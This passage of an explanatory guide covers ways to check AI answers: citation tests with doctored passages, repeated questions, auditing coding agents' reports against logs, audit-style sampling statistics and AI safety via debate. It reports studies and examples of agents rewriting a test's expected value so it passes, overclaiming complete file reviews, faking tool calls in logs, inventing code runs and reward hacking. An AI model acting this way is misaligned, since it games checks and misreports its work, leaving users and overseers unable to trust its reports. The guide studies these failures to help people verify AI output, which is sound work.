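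The control matters most for passages that an answer already cites for another sentence. The model cited these somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time after the pasting, but it had cited all of them before, so the high rate only reflected how the researchers had chosen the passages.

For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the control rate was zero, so the pasted words caused all of the change. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same model by rewarding correct answers. The table shows how often the citation moved to the doctored passage:

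| Question set | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (other web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan found that the original model's rate was roughly one in seven on Wikipedia questions and closer to one in eight across all three sets. The extra training didn't help. The experiment could probably have detected a change of about seven points, and the only statistically significant difference was a worse result for R-Search on RAGTruth. This is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' argument, since rewarding correct answers doesn't reward honest citations. However, the agents had to work from five fixed passages and couldn't search, so they might cite differently in normal use.

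These rates are far below the 57% for Command R+. Wallat and colleagues left out the reruns where the phrase didn't reappear, but this explains only part of the gap. Even if none of those reruns cited the doctored passage, including them would still leave the Command R+ rate at 36% to 40%. The models and the choice of phrases also differed.

The model may also have just been following its instructions, which were to answer only from the passages, since the pasted words were in the doctored one. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but didn't check by hand how often it applies. The test shows most directly that citations can follow matching words, but it doesn't show how many of the answers came from memory.

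Matching by words would be a problem for the woman, because if a model produced "six months" from memory and then looked for a page with those words, it could easily pick Knowsley Council's.

If a cited source is current and supports the claim, a reader can rely on it no matter how the model found it. But a good citation doesn't prove that the model did research, or that the uncited sentences around it are based on the same source.

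### Changing the source

Wallat and colleagues suggest another condition for a faithful citation, which they didn't test. If someone alters the relevant fact in the cited document, the model should change its statement, or base it on other evidence or its memory instead. Anyone can try this with a chatbot that accepts pasted text.

In the planning example, the woman could copy the table of time limits from the *Procedural Guide* and make a second copy in which the limit for refused householder applications is 20 weeks instead of 12. She would then start three new conversations, one without a document, one with the real table and one with the altered table, and ask in each how long she has to appeal. The false number should be one the model is unlikely to produce from memory. Using 20 weeks also changes the conclusion, because it would give her until 28 September.

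| No document | Real table | Altered table | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 12 weeks | 20 weeks | The answer follows the table |
| Six months | Six months | Six months | The model ignores the table or uses the wrong row |
| 12 weeks | 12 weeks | 12 weeks | The answer comes from memory, although the real table supports it |
| Six months | 12 weeks | 12 weeks, with a warning that the table looks wrong | The model uses the table but also compares it with something else |

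The first two conversations are the control. Without them, if the AI answered "12 weeks" when given the altered table, she couldn't tell whether the answer came from memory.

A model that follows the altered table would also follow an outdated page, so passing this test doesn't make its answers true. The test also shows only what the model does with pasted text now, not how it produced an earlier answer. And the woman has to find the right row before she can alter it, which already gives her the deadline. The method is more useful to an evaluator, or to someone deciding whether to use a system for many documents, than to a reader with one question.

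### Asking again in new conversations

Repeating a question takes less effort. The woman could ask in five new conversations how long she has to appeal against the refusal, using the same words each time and leaving out the earlier answer. She should also turn off any feature that carries information over from past chats.

Five different answers would mean that the model has no stable answer, as with Kalai's birthday. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that a widely used chatbot also confidently gave three different titles for his dissertation, all wrong. If she got "six months" three times and "12 weeks" twice, a majority vote would give her the wrong deadline. The split would still help, because it suggests that there are two rules and that she needs to find out which one covers her.

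She might also get "six months" all five times, because the general rule is so common online. If the chatbot searches the web, all five conversations may also rely on the same page. Agreement shows that an answer is stable, but it can still be wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered either two or three every time. The right answer is one, so at least five of the ten attempts gave the same wrong number.

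Disagreement is therefore a good reason to check a claim, but a consequential claim is worth checking even when there is agreement.

### Questioning the answer

A reader can also ask, in the same conversation, for the exact passage behind a claim and check it like any other quotation. Even if the quotation is genuine and supports the claim, she won't know whether the model used the passage when it wrote the answer or found it only after she asked.

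Asking the model what would change its conclusion can reveal a condition the answer left out. For the planning answer, a useful reply would be that the limit is shorter if the application was for work on a house, which the woman could check against her own papers in a minute. But the reply is new text, so it doesn't show that the model considered the condition the first time. A reply that lists no exceptions also doesn't prove there are none.

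She could also push back without offering evidence, by writing "I don't think that's right." She shouldn't suggest a deadline herself, because the model might simply adopt it. If the model switches to a different deadline, the sure tone of its first answer meant little, but she still doesn't know which deadline is correct. If it repeats "six months", it may have good evidence or may just be consistently wrong. She should look for a source in the reply that she can open and read, such as article 37 of the Order.

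## Checking what an agent says it has done

An AI agent that edits files or runs programs usually finishes by reporting on its own work, with claims such as "all tests pass", "I read the full report" or "the result replicates". The evidence for these claims is the log (the record of each action the agent took and what came back), the files the agent left behind, and what happens when someone else repeats the action; no publication can confirm them.

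The check has three steps:

1. Find the claim on which acceptance of the work depends.
2. Find the logged action that would have made the claim true, and read its full output.
3. Repeat that action independently, in a copy that the agent can't alter.

| Claim | What the log should contain | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass" | A test run after the last edit, with its complete output | Run the original tests on the delivered code |
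| "I read the full report" | The text of every page, returned by a tool | Read the pages missing from the log and see whether they change the conclusion |
| "The result replicates" | A second complete run, with its settings | Run the experiment several times from a clean start |

One repeat may not be enough. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five agent set-ups on 108 tasks, five times each. The score changed bands between runs on 18% to 46% of the tasks, depending on the agent.

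### A passing test with the wrong date

Suppose a planning consultant has a small program that calculates the last day for an appeal. It allows six months for every refusal, so one of its 24 tests fails. The correct deadline in that test is 3 August, for a house extension refused on 11 May 2026. He asks a coding agent to fix the program, and the agent replies, "Householder deadlines now work. All 24 tests pass."

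He will use the program for clients' appeals, so the claim that matters is that householder deadlines now work. The log shows a test run after the last edit, with 24 passes. The agent's second sentence is therefore true. But when he compares the test file with the version from before the agent started, he finds this change:

```
- assert last_day("householder", "2026-05-11") == "2026-08-03"
+ assert last_day("householder", "2026-05-11") == "2026-11-11"
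```

The agent changed the test's expected date to match the program's wrong answer instead of fixing the program. To confirm this, the consultant copies the delivered program into a new folder, restores the original tests and runs them. The householder test fails again. If the agent had set the testing tool to skip that test, the output would have been "23 passed, 1 skipped", which many tools treat as a success.

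An agent may have edited a test because the old one was wrong. Here the consultant can find out by checking the expected date against the 2015 Order. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a comparison of four coding agents, found edits to test files in 445 of 504 steps, mostly because the task asked for new tests. It therefore screened for narrower signs of cheating, including new skip markers and code that passed the agent's tests but failed the original ones. It found neither of these, but it confirmed 13 overclaims, including messages that claimed the work was complete when none of the hidden tests passed.

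Even tests that an agent writes in good faith may cover too little. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features to programs in stages, and 73.8% of the stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the benchmark's hidden tests, only slightly more than the 50.4% of all stages that did.

### How often the reports are wrong

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the logs of the work. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or did not fully support it. By that definition, 37.2% of the reports had at least one unfaithful claim. The sessions came from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, so the rate could be different inside companies.

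Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated what it had achieved, often after doing some real work. One agent reported that a plugin should start normally because a test had finished in 19 milliseconds. The test had used a stand-in for the real software, and the plugin froze when the user next tried it. Another agent sent off a fix for a website and reported that the site was "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for the previous version.

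Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested the claim "I read everything". They asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as a company's billing code or a collection of proofs, and to report how they had scoped the review. Everything fitted within each model's reading limit. A program counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in a tool's output. Where files were missing, another model judged whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it out or explicitly claimed a full review. These are the results for six of the models:

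| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Left the gap out | Claimed a full review | Misleading, as a share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% | 75% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 10% | 15% | 42% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% | 96% |

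Across all 12 models, 67.9% of reviews were incomplete, and 80.4% of those (about 55% of all reviews) were misleading. Agents that wrongly claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

These rates are for demanding work. Smyth and colleagues made the file sets large and scattered the evidence because simpler sets didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They used only five tasks, which they developed mainly by testing Claude Opus. In the small coding tasks of *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), most of the 14 agent set-ups had no runs out of 12 in which they both took a shortcut and reported the job as done.

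Developers' own tests can also give much lower rates. In one test, Anthropic shows a model the transcript of a coding session with failures that a user would probably miss, such as tests that didn't pass, and asks it to summarise the work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model failed to disclose the problems in 3.7% of its summaries. On what appears to be the same test, Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries 4.6% of the time and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 65.2% of the time, according to the company blog Digital Applied (2026).

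Fable 5 nevertheless misled the user in 40 of its 53 incomplete file reviews. One likely reason is that a failed test is visible in the transcript, while an unopened file leaves no entry, so the model has to detect the omission. A low rate of misleading reports on the first task is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on the second.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags cover more than false reports, so the count doesn't show how often either model made them. OpenAI advised users to supervise GPT-5.6's coding work, especially on long tasks, as quoted in Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

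### Agent-as-a-Verifier

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, built a system that automates the check. It works on a finished task as follows:

1. One model reads the task, the log and the final answer, and lists the agent's claims and which claims rely on which others. It does this before any checks run, so their results can't influence the list.
2. Another model writes a contract, a list of what the finished work must satisfy. It sees only the task and basic information about the starting files. Because it never sees the agent's account, the agent can't shrink the goal to something like "the provided tests pass".
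3. Other models challenge the list of checks, propose ways to carry them out, run them and review the evidence.
4. An ordinary program, not a model, turns the results into a verdict.

The possible statuses, from weakest to strongest, are refuted, unverified, partial and verified. "Partial" means that every check that ran was successful but at least one couldn't run. An intermediate claim takes the weakest status among its own checks and the claims it relies on:

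status of a claim = min(result of its own checks, statuses of the claims it relies on)

In the consultant's case, the claim "the tests confirm the householder deadline" depends on two other claims. "All 24 tests pass" is verified, but "the tests contain the right dates" is refuted, so the claim about the deadline is refuted too.

This rule doesn't apply to the final outcome, which the system tests against the contract. For the consultant, the contract would require the program to give 3 August for a householder refusal on 11 May 2026, and his program fails that test. But if the agent had fixed the program and invented the test run, the outcome could pass even though part of the report was false. The system also won't verify an outcome from the log alone, so at least one check has to examine the delivered work.

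Sun and colleagues first used the system to choose the best of five recorded attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks. It succeeded on 80 tasks, while a method in which the same model scored the attempts by reading their logs succeeded on 74. Only 36 tasks had both good and bad attempts, and of those the system succeeded on 30 and the log-reading method on 24. A task counted as a success if a good attempt was among those ranked first, so ties could have helped a system with only a few possible verdicts.

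They then let an agent use the system while it worked:

| Tasks | Agent alone | Agent with the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 63 of 87 | 73 of 87 |
| CyberGym (finding software flaws) | 37 of 50 | 45 of 50 |

The agent solved 30 tasks only with the verifier and nine only without it, so the overall improvement is unlikely to be luck. But the verifier made the work take about ten times as long, and on the first two sets it could send the agent back to work as many as three times. Sun and colleagues didn't test an agent that had the same extra time without the verifier, so some of the gain may have come from the additional work.

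The system also caught a faulty solution that had passed the benchmark's own tests. The task was to write fast code for a matrix calculation whose result always had to satisfy a stated equation. After trying 4,083 inputs, the verifier found one for which the equation failed. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent exploited the scoring. It could also be an ordinary numerical bug, since the failing input contained values around 10²³. However, the agent's log included an earlier stress test that had failed in a similar way, and the agent had kept the faulty code.

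The system sometimes chose the wrong attempt because it had relied on the agent's own work. In one task, an agent repaired a database, and the verifier then checked the answer against the repaired version. Replacing the verifier's model with a stronger one didn't fix this. The consultant would make the same mistake if he took the correct deadline from the program he was checking. In two other tasks, the system rejected the only good attempt because it read an instruction too literally.

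### Gaps in the log and the agent's explanation

Logs can be incomplete, so a missing entry doesn't always mean that the agent skipped the work. Some tools record the actions of subagents, helpers that an agent delegates work to, in separate log files. Smyth and colleagues had to collect these logs before they could measure what an agent had read. Someone with only the main log might wrongly conclude that the agent ignored files that a subagent had opened.

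Log entries can also be damaged. In one of Sun and colleagues' tests, the log was missing the output showing which version of a program was installed. The verifier treated the missing version number as proof that the agent had used the wrong version, and rejected correct work. A stronger model found the answer in other entries. Yang and colleagues couldn't settle 56 of the 395 disputed claims they collected, because the records weren't enough to establish the state of the work.

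A gap in the log leaves a claim unsupported, but repeating the action may settle whether it is true. The consultant can rerun his tests without a log. A claim about the past, such as "I read every file", is harder to check, and he should treat any files missing from the log as unread.

An agent may also falsify its log. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the evaluation organisation METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, as Smyth and colleagues recount. The log is much better evidence if separate software writes it and the agent can't edit it.

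Asking the agent to explain a gap doesn't provide independent evidence, because the explanation comes from the system whose claim is in doubt. In April 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, described an early example in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run Python code when it had no tool for doing so. When challenged, it sometimes defended the claim by making up more details, such as that it had used a laptop outside ChatGPT.

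According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims to training that rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for honestly admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled users in 93.6% of the file reviews they left incomplete. This doesn't show that the training had no effect, because those reviews, unlike the training tasks, could be completed, and there was no comparison with models trained without it.

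The model's written reasoning has a similar weakness. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. An explanation is still useful if it points to a specific file or log entry the reader can open.

A log that contradicts an agent's report proves the report wrong, but it doesn't prove that the agent lied. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reports "All tests passed" after a logged failure. Without evidence of what the agent had concluded about the test, the consultant can't tell whether it lied, but can reject the work either way.

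### Automated science

Research agents that design experiments, run them and write up the results often don't come with the records needed for these checks. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 such systems, mostly for research on AI. Of these, 83% had public code, but only 38% had public execution logs or random seeds (the starting values that make a run repeatable), which are needed to reproduce a result. Only 38% had any reported method for checking that a finding was new.

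Nine of the systems could run an experiment, evaluate the result and choose the next step without a person. In seven, the check was only a mechanical rerun. The developers of the eighth claimed a stronger check, but nobody else had confirmed it. The ninth had external validation during its work, but that system predates language-model agents.

Rerunning the code can show that it produces the same number again, but not that the experiment was fair, that the finding is new or that the agent didn't pick the best of many attempts. For most of these systems, outsiders can't check those things from what the developers have released.

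The survey's figures are approximate. They describe what developers disclosed, and some developers may have run checks they didn't report. The two people who classified the systems also agreed less often about autonomy and novelty checks than about which files were public.

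## What one check tells about the rest of the answer

When the woman looked up her appeal deadline, she found that the answer had it wrong. Four of the answer's six claims were right, but she couldn't have known that from the failed check. How much she can learn about the other claims from one check depends on how she chose the claim to check.

She did a targeted check, choosing the deadline for its consequences. It settled whether she should prepare an appeal, but it gave no error rate for the rest of the answer, because the claim that matters most may be harder or easier to get right than the others. Auditors of company accounts face the same limit. *AS 1105*, a standard from the PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of American public companies, lets an auditor select items because they are large, suspicious or prone to error. But the results "cannot be projected to the entire population".

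A random check helps estimate an error rate, but it will probably miss a single fatal mistake. Suppose a research agent writes the woman a report with 40 claims, one of them wrong. If she checks three at random, she has a 7.5% chance of finding the mistake. If she checks 20, she still has only a 50% chance.

### Updating after a pass or a failure

A random check also says something about what kind of answer she is reading. Suppose that careful answers get 2% of their claims wrong, that careless answers get 30% wrong, and that both kinds are equally common. She checks one claim at random and it is correct. Bayes' rule then gives

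P(careless after one pass) = (0.5 × 0.70) ÷ (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 42%

The same calculation works for other results. The last column is the share of the unchecked claims that she should expect to be wrong.

| Result of random checks | Chance that the answer is careless | Expected errors among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 16% |
| One pass | 42% | 14% |
| Five passes | 16% | 6% |
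| One failure | 94% | 28% |
| One failure and eight passes | 50% | 16% |

A pass changes little because even careless answers get most claims right. It multiplies the odds that the answer is careless by 0.70 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.71. A failure multiplies those odds by 0.30 ÷ 0.02, or 15, because careful answers produce so few failures, so it takes eight passes to cancel one failure.

For a targeted check, she would need the error rates for that kind of claim. Suppose careful answers get exceptions to legal rules wrong 10% of the time and careless ones 40%. A wrong deadline would then raise the chance that the answer is careless to 80% instead of 94%, because careful answers sometimes get exceptions wrong too. If nearly every answer gets a claim right, perhaps that appeals are free, she would learn almost nothing by confirming it.

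The table's figures also depend on her verdicts being correct. If she relied on a checker model that flags 85% of wrong claims and 10% of right ones, a flag on a random claim would raise the chance of "careless" to only 74%.

### Claims that fail together

The calculation for five passes assumes the claims are independent, meaning that once she knows whether an answer is careful or careless, the result for one claim doesn't help predict the result for another. Claims from the same source often break this assumption. If all five came from one page, and that page was either right throughout or wrong throughout, five passes would be no more evidence than one, and the chance that the answer is careless would be 42% instead of 16%.

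One search can have the same effect if it returns only pages about other kinds of application. Claims can also depend directly on each other, as in the planning answer, where the false deadline and the false "yes" are one mistake.

When several claims share a source and one fails a check, a reader learns more about the other claims from that source and less about the rest of the answer. If she has time for only a few random checks, she learns more by spreading them over claims with different sources.

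### No errors in *n* checks

An evaluator who checks *n* claims at random and finds no errors can use the rule of three to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. This method doesn't assume that there are just two kinds of answer.

The rule estimates how high the error rate *p* could be before a sample with no errors would be surprising. The chance of finding no errors in n independent checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

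| Random checks without an error | Rule of three | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

Five passes can't rule out an error rate of 40%. The earlier calculation was more reassuring because it assumed that the rate was either 2% or 30%, and that the two were equally likely before any checks.

The rule also requires independent checks. If an evaluator takes 300 claims from only ten answers, and the error rate varies widely between answers, his sample may not represent the rest. He would do better to take a few claims from each of 100 answers. He also has to allow for errors he fails to recognise. If his checks catch only half of the wrong claims, the bound doubles from about 3/n to about 6/n.

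### Checking the largest items and sampling the rest

Auditors have long combined targeted and random checks, since a single huge invoice can matter more than thousands of small ones. PCAOB's *AS 2315* describes a procedure with these steps:

1. Pick out every item too important to leave to chance, such as one that could by itself contain more error than the accounts can tolerate, and examine all of those.
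2. Draw a representative sample from the remaining items, all of which must have a chance of selection.
3. Project the errors in the sample to the items it came from.
4. Add the errors from the first step, and compare the total with the largest error the auditor can tolerate.

In the standard's example, an auditor examines 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements of $3,000. Because the sample is a twentieth of the items, the projected overstatement is $60,000. If the auditor had also found $5,000 of errors in large items examined separately, the total would be $65,000, because only the errors from the sample are multiplied.

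The analogy with AI answers isn't perfect. Errors in accounts add up, so an auditor can tolerate them up to a certain total, but the woman loses her appeal if the deadline is wrong, even if everything else is right. Each invoice also has an amount on it, whereas someone has to judge how much depends on a claim.

Other parts of the audit procedure apply well to AI answers. An auditor can't find missing invoices by sampling the recorded ones, and has to start from something like shipping records. Similarly, an evaluator can't find what an answer left out by sampling its claims.

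Under the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British standard on audit sampling, an auditor who can't examine a selected item must count it as an error unless another suitable test is possible. An evaluator who skips every claim whose source is behind a paywall may underestimate the error rate, because those claims could be wrong more often than the others.

### More checks on consequential claims

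An evaluator who cannot check every consequential claim in thousands of answers can divide the claims into groups, called strata, and sample some groups more heavily than others.

Suppose his answers contain 10,000 claims, of which 1,000 are consequential. He checks 200 of these and 100 of the others:

| Stratum | Claims | Checked | Wrong | Error rate | Estimated wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
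| Consequential | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 10% | 100 |
| Other | 9,000 | 100 | 3 | 3% | 270 |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 23 | | 370 |

The raw error rate in his sample is 23 out of 300, or 7.7%. This is far too high for the whole set, because two-thirds of his checks went to a group that makes up a tenth of the claims. To correct for this, he weights each stratum's error rate by its share of all claims:

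overall rate = (0.1 × 10%) + (0.9 × 3%) = 3.7%

In other words, each consequential claim he checked represents five claims, and each of the others represents 90. The overall figure has a 95% margin of error of plus or minus about three percentage points, and nearly all of that comes from the 100 checks on the less important claims. He should also report the 10% for consequential claims, because it is more useful than the 3.7% to a reader making a decision.

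Auditors sometimes sample individual dollars or pounds instead of items. As FRC explains, an invoice for £10,000 is then 100 times as likely to be selected as one for £100. An evaluator could similarly sample claims in proportion to their estimated losses. With the earlier guesses of 1,800, 60 and 5 minutes for the woman's deadline, fee and decision time, the evaluator would select the deadline about 97% of the time. The share of failures in such a sample estimates how much of the total potential loss comes from wrong claims, not how many claims are wrong.

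### Joining human checks to automated ones

A checker model can check all 10,000 claims, but its verdicts are biased. Human checks are more accurate, but there are too few of them for a precise estimate. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in the journal *Science* in 2023, combines the two. People check a random sample of the claims that the model has checked, and the evaluator uses the difference between their verdicts to correct the model's overall rate:

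estimate = model's rate on all claims + (human rate − model's rate) on the sample

Suppose the checker model flags 2,500 of the 10,000 claims, or 25%. People check 200 at random and find 37 unsupported. The model had flagged 46 of those 200, including 31 of the 37, so it missed six unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 15 supported ones. It flagged 23% of the sample, while people found 18.5% unsupported. The correction is therefore −4.5 percentage points, which gives an estimate that 20.5% of all 10,000 claims are unsupported.

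| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 25.0% | 0.4 points, but biased |
| 200 human checks alone | 18.5% | 2.7 points |
| Both combined | 20.5% | 2.3 points |
| Both combined, with the model's part scaled by 0.62 | 19.7% | 2.0 points |

The combined estimate is higher than the human one because the sample happened to contain a smaller share of flagged claims than the full set, 23% instead of 25%. The last row uses a later version of the method, PPI++, which gives less weight to the model's verdicts when they match people's less closely. In this example, it makes 200 human checks about as precise as 370 would be on their own.

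The improvement depends on how good the checker model is. If its verdicts were unrelated to the human ones, the basic method would be less precise than the human checks alone. The sample also has to be random. If people reviewed only flagged claims, they would never see the six that the model missed, and the correction would be wrong.

The method gives a rate for a whole set of claims, so the woman can't use it to find out whether her deadline is right. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies the method to rankings, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) cites a version for stratified samples.

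### Letting an opponent choose the claim

A third way to choose a claim is to leave the choice to an opponent who wants the answer to fail. If a capable opponent searches the whole answer for its worst mistake and the claim it attacks turns out to be true, that is evidence that the claims it didn't attack are also true.

The strength of that evidence depends on the opponent's skill. Suppose half of all 40-claim reports contain exactly one wrong claim, and the person who checks the chosen claim always judges it correctly.

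| Who chooses the claim | Chance of choosing the wrong claim, if there is one | Chance that the report still has a wrong claim after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 2.5% | 49% |
| Weak opponent | 50% | 33% |
| Good opponent | 80% | 17% |
| Nearly perfect opponent | 99% | 1% |

Checking one claim picked by a nearly perfect opponent is more informative than 30 random checks. It still doesn't estimate an error rate, because the opponent picks the worst claim rather than a typical one.

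*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) bases a training method on this idea. Two AI models take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Each model is rewarded for winning. The method aims to let people supervise systems that know more than they do, since the judge has to settle only the point on which the debate ends.

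One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice, one of the models, claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. To defend her total, she has to give a count for each half of the range, and she says there are 15 up to 50 and 11 above it. Because the total is too high, at least one of these counts must be wrong. Bob, her opponent, points to the upper half. She splits that into two counts, he points to the wrong one, and they continue until she has to claim that 91 is prime. The judge can see that 91 is 7 × 13, and Alice loses. The judge has learned that the original total was false by adding a few small numbers and testing one number for primality. If Alice had given the right total and defended it truthfully, Bob would have had no false count to point to.

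Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little the judge has to read. In their version, Alice writes down every step of a computation, and Bob either accepts it or points to one step that doesn't follow from its inputs. For a computation with *s* simple yes-or-no steps, the judge needs to read at most

log₂(s) + 3 bits

For about a million steps, this comes to 23 bits, of which 20 give the location of the disputed step and three give its inputs and output. A human judge would need more information to understand a disputed sentence about planning law, but wouldn't read the other steps either.

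### What has to be true for this to work

The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob never overlooks a mistake, but real models do overlook mistakes. According to Irving and colleagues, the method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Whether this is true in a given setting has to be tested by experiment.

The opponent also has to be trying to make the answer fail. A second copy of the model that wrote the planning answer might also treat the six-month limit as correct and attack the claim about costs instead. The woman would then check the costs, find them correct and feel reassured about the deadline, which the opponent never challenged.

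For one check to tell us much about the rest of an answer, a single flaw must also matter to the conclusion. It does in a sum or a chain of deductions, but less so in an argument from many weak pieces of evidence, where the conclusion may survive the loss of one. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it.

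The hardest problem is that an argument can be wrong without anyone being able to find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments problem" in 2020. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into parts so difficult that neither side can tell which one is false. The honest debater may know there is a mistake but loses because they can't point to it.

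In their solution, Bob gives each part a probability of being true instead of choosing one to attack. Alice then has to find a probability that is clearly too high or too low, and the debate continues there. If she has hidden her mistake so well that even she can't find it, Bob can give low probabilities to many parts, and she can't show which of those probabilities are unreasonable.

This also defeats correct arguments whose conclusion would change if the probabilities of their parts changed slightly. The guarantee that an honest Alice can win therefore covers only "stable" arguments, where such small changes don't affect the conclusion. Three other researchers found an error in the definition of stability in the first version of the proof and corrected it in the July 2026 version.

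### Experiments with debate

Irving and colleagues ran their own experiment with handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image and argued for different digits by revealing one pixel at a time, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the revealed pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when an honest program and a lying one chose the pixels. Accuracy fell to 74.4% when the lying program didn't have to name its digit beforehand and could change it during the game.

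Later experiments used language and had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge could see everything, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly. Many studies also compared debate with "consultancy", in which one model argues for an assigned answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, which makes it an unusually bad adviser.

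*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) avoided that problem by having a strong model defend its own answer to a programming or logic question. A second copy of the model, the critic, then agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The table shows how much adding the critic improved the judge's macro F1 score over using the first model's defense alone.

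| Task | Strong model | Judge | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |

The last two changes could easily be chance. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the objections without testing them. Because these two differences occurred together, the experiment can't show which one matters more. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

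More rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference. This is useful for ordinary readers, who are more likely to ask for one objection than for a debate.

Debate may be more valuable in training, which was its original purpose. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when training used the correct answers.

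However, this worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the critic's replies to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long text. An opponent rewarded for winning may therefore learn to attack true claims convincingly, and a judge who doesn't check the attack will reject good answers.

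Carro and colleagues tested people as well as models. Their judges chose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference. Among AI judges with no assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance.

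The result for people is encouraging but less impressive than it may look. Carro and colleagues designed the study so that about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic, and a coin toss would have been right 50% of the time. The percentages suggest there were 92 judges in this comparison. If so, the improvement is statistically significant, but the final 57.6% isn't clearly better than a coin toss. A vote among several judges, weighted by their confidence, reached 65.3%.

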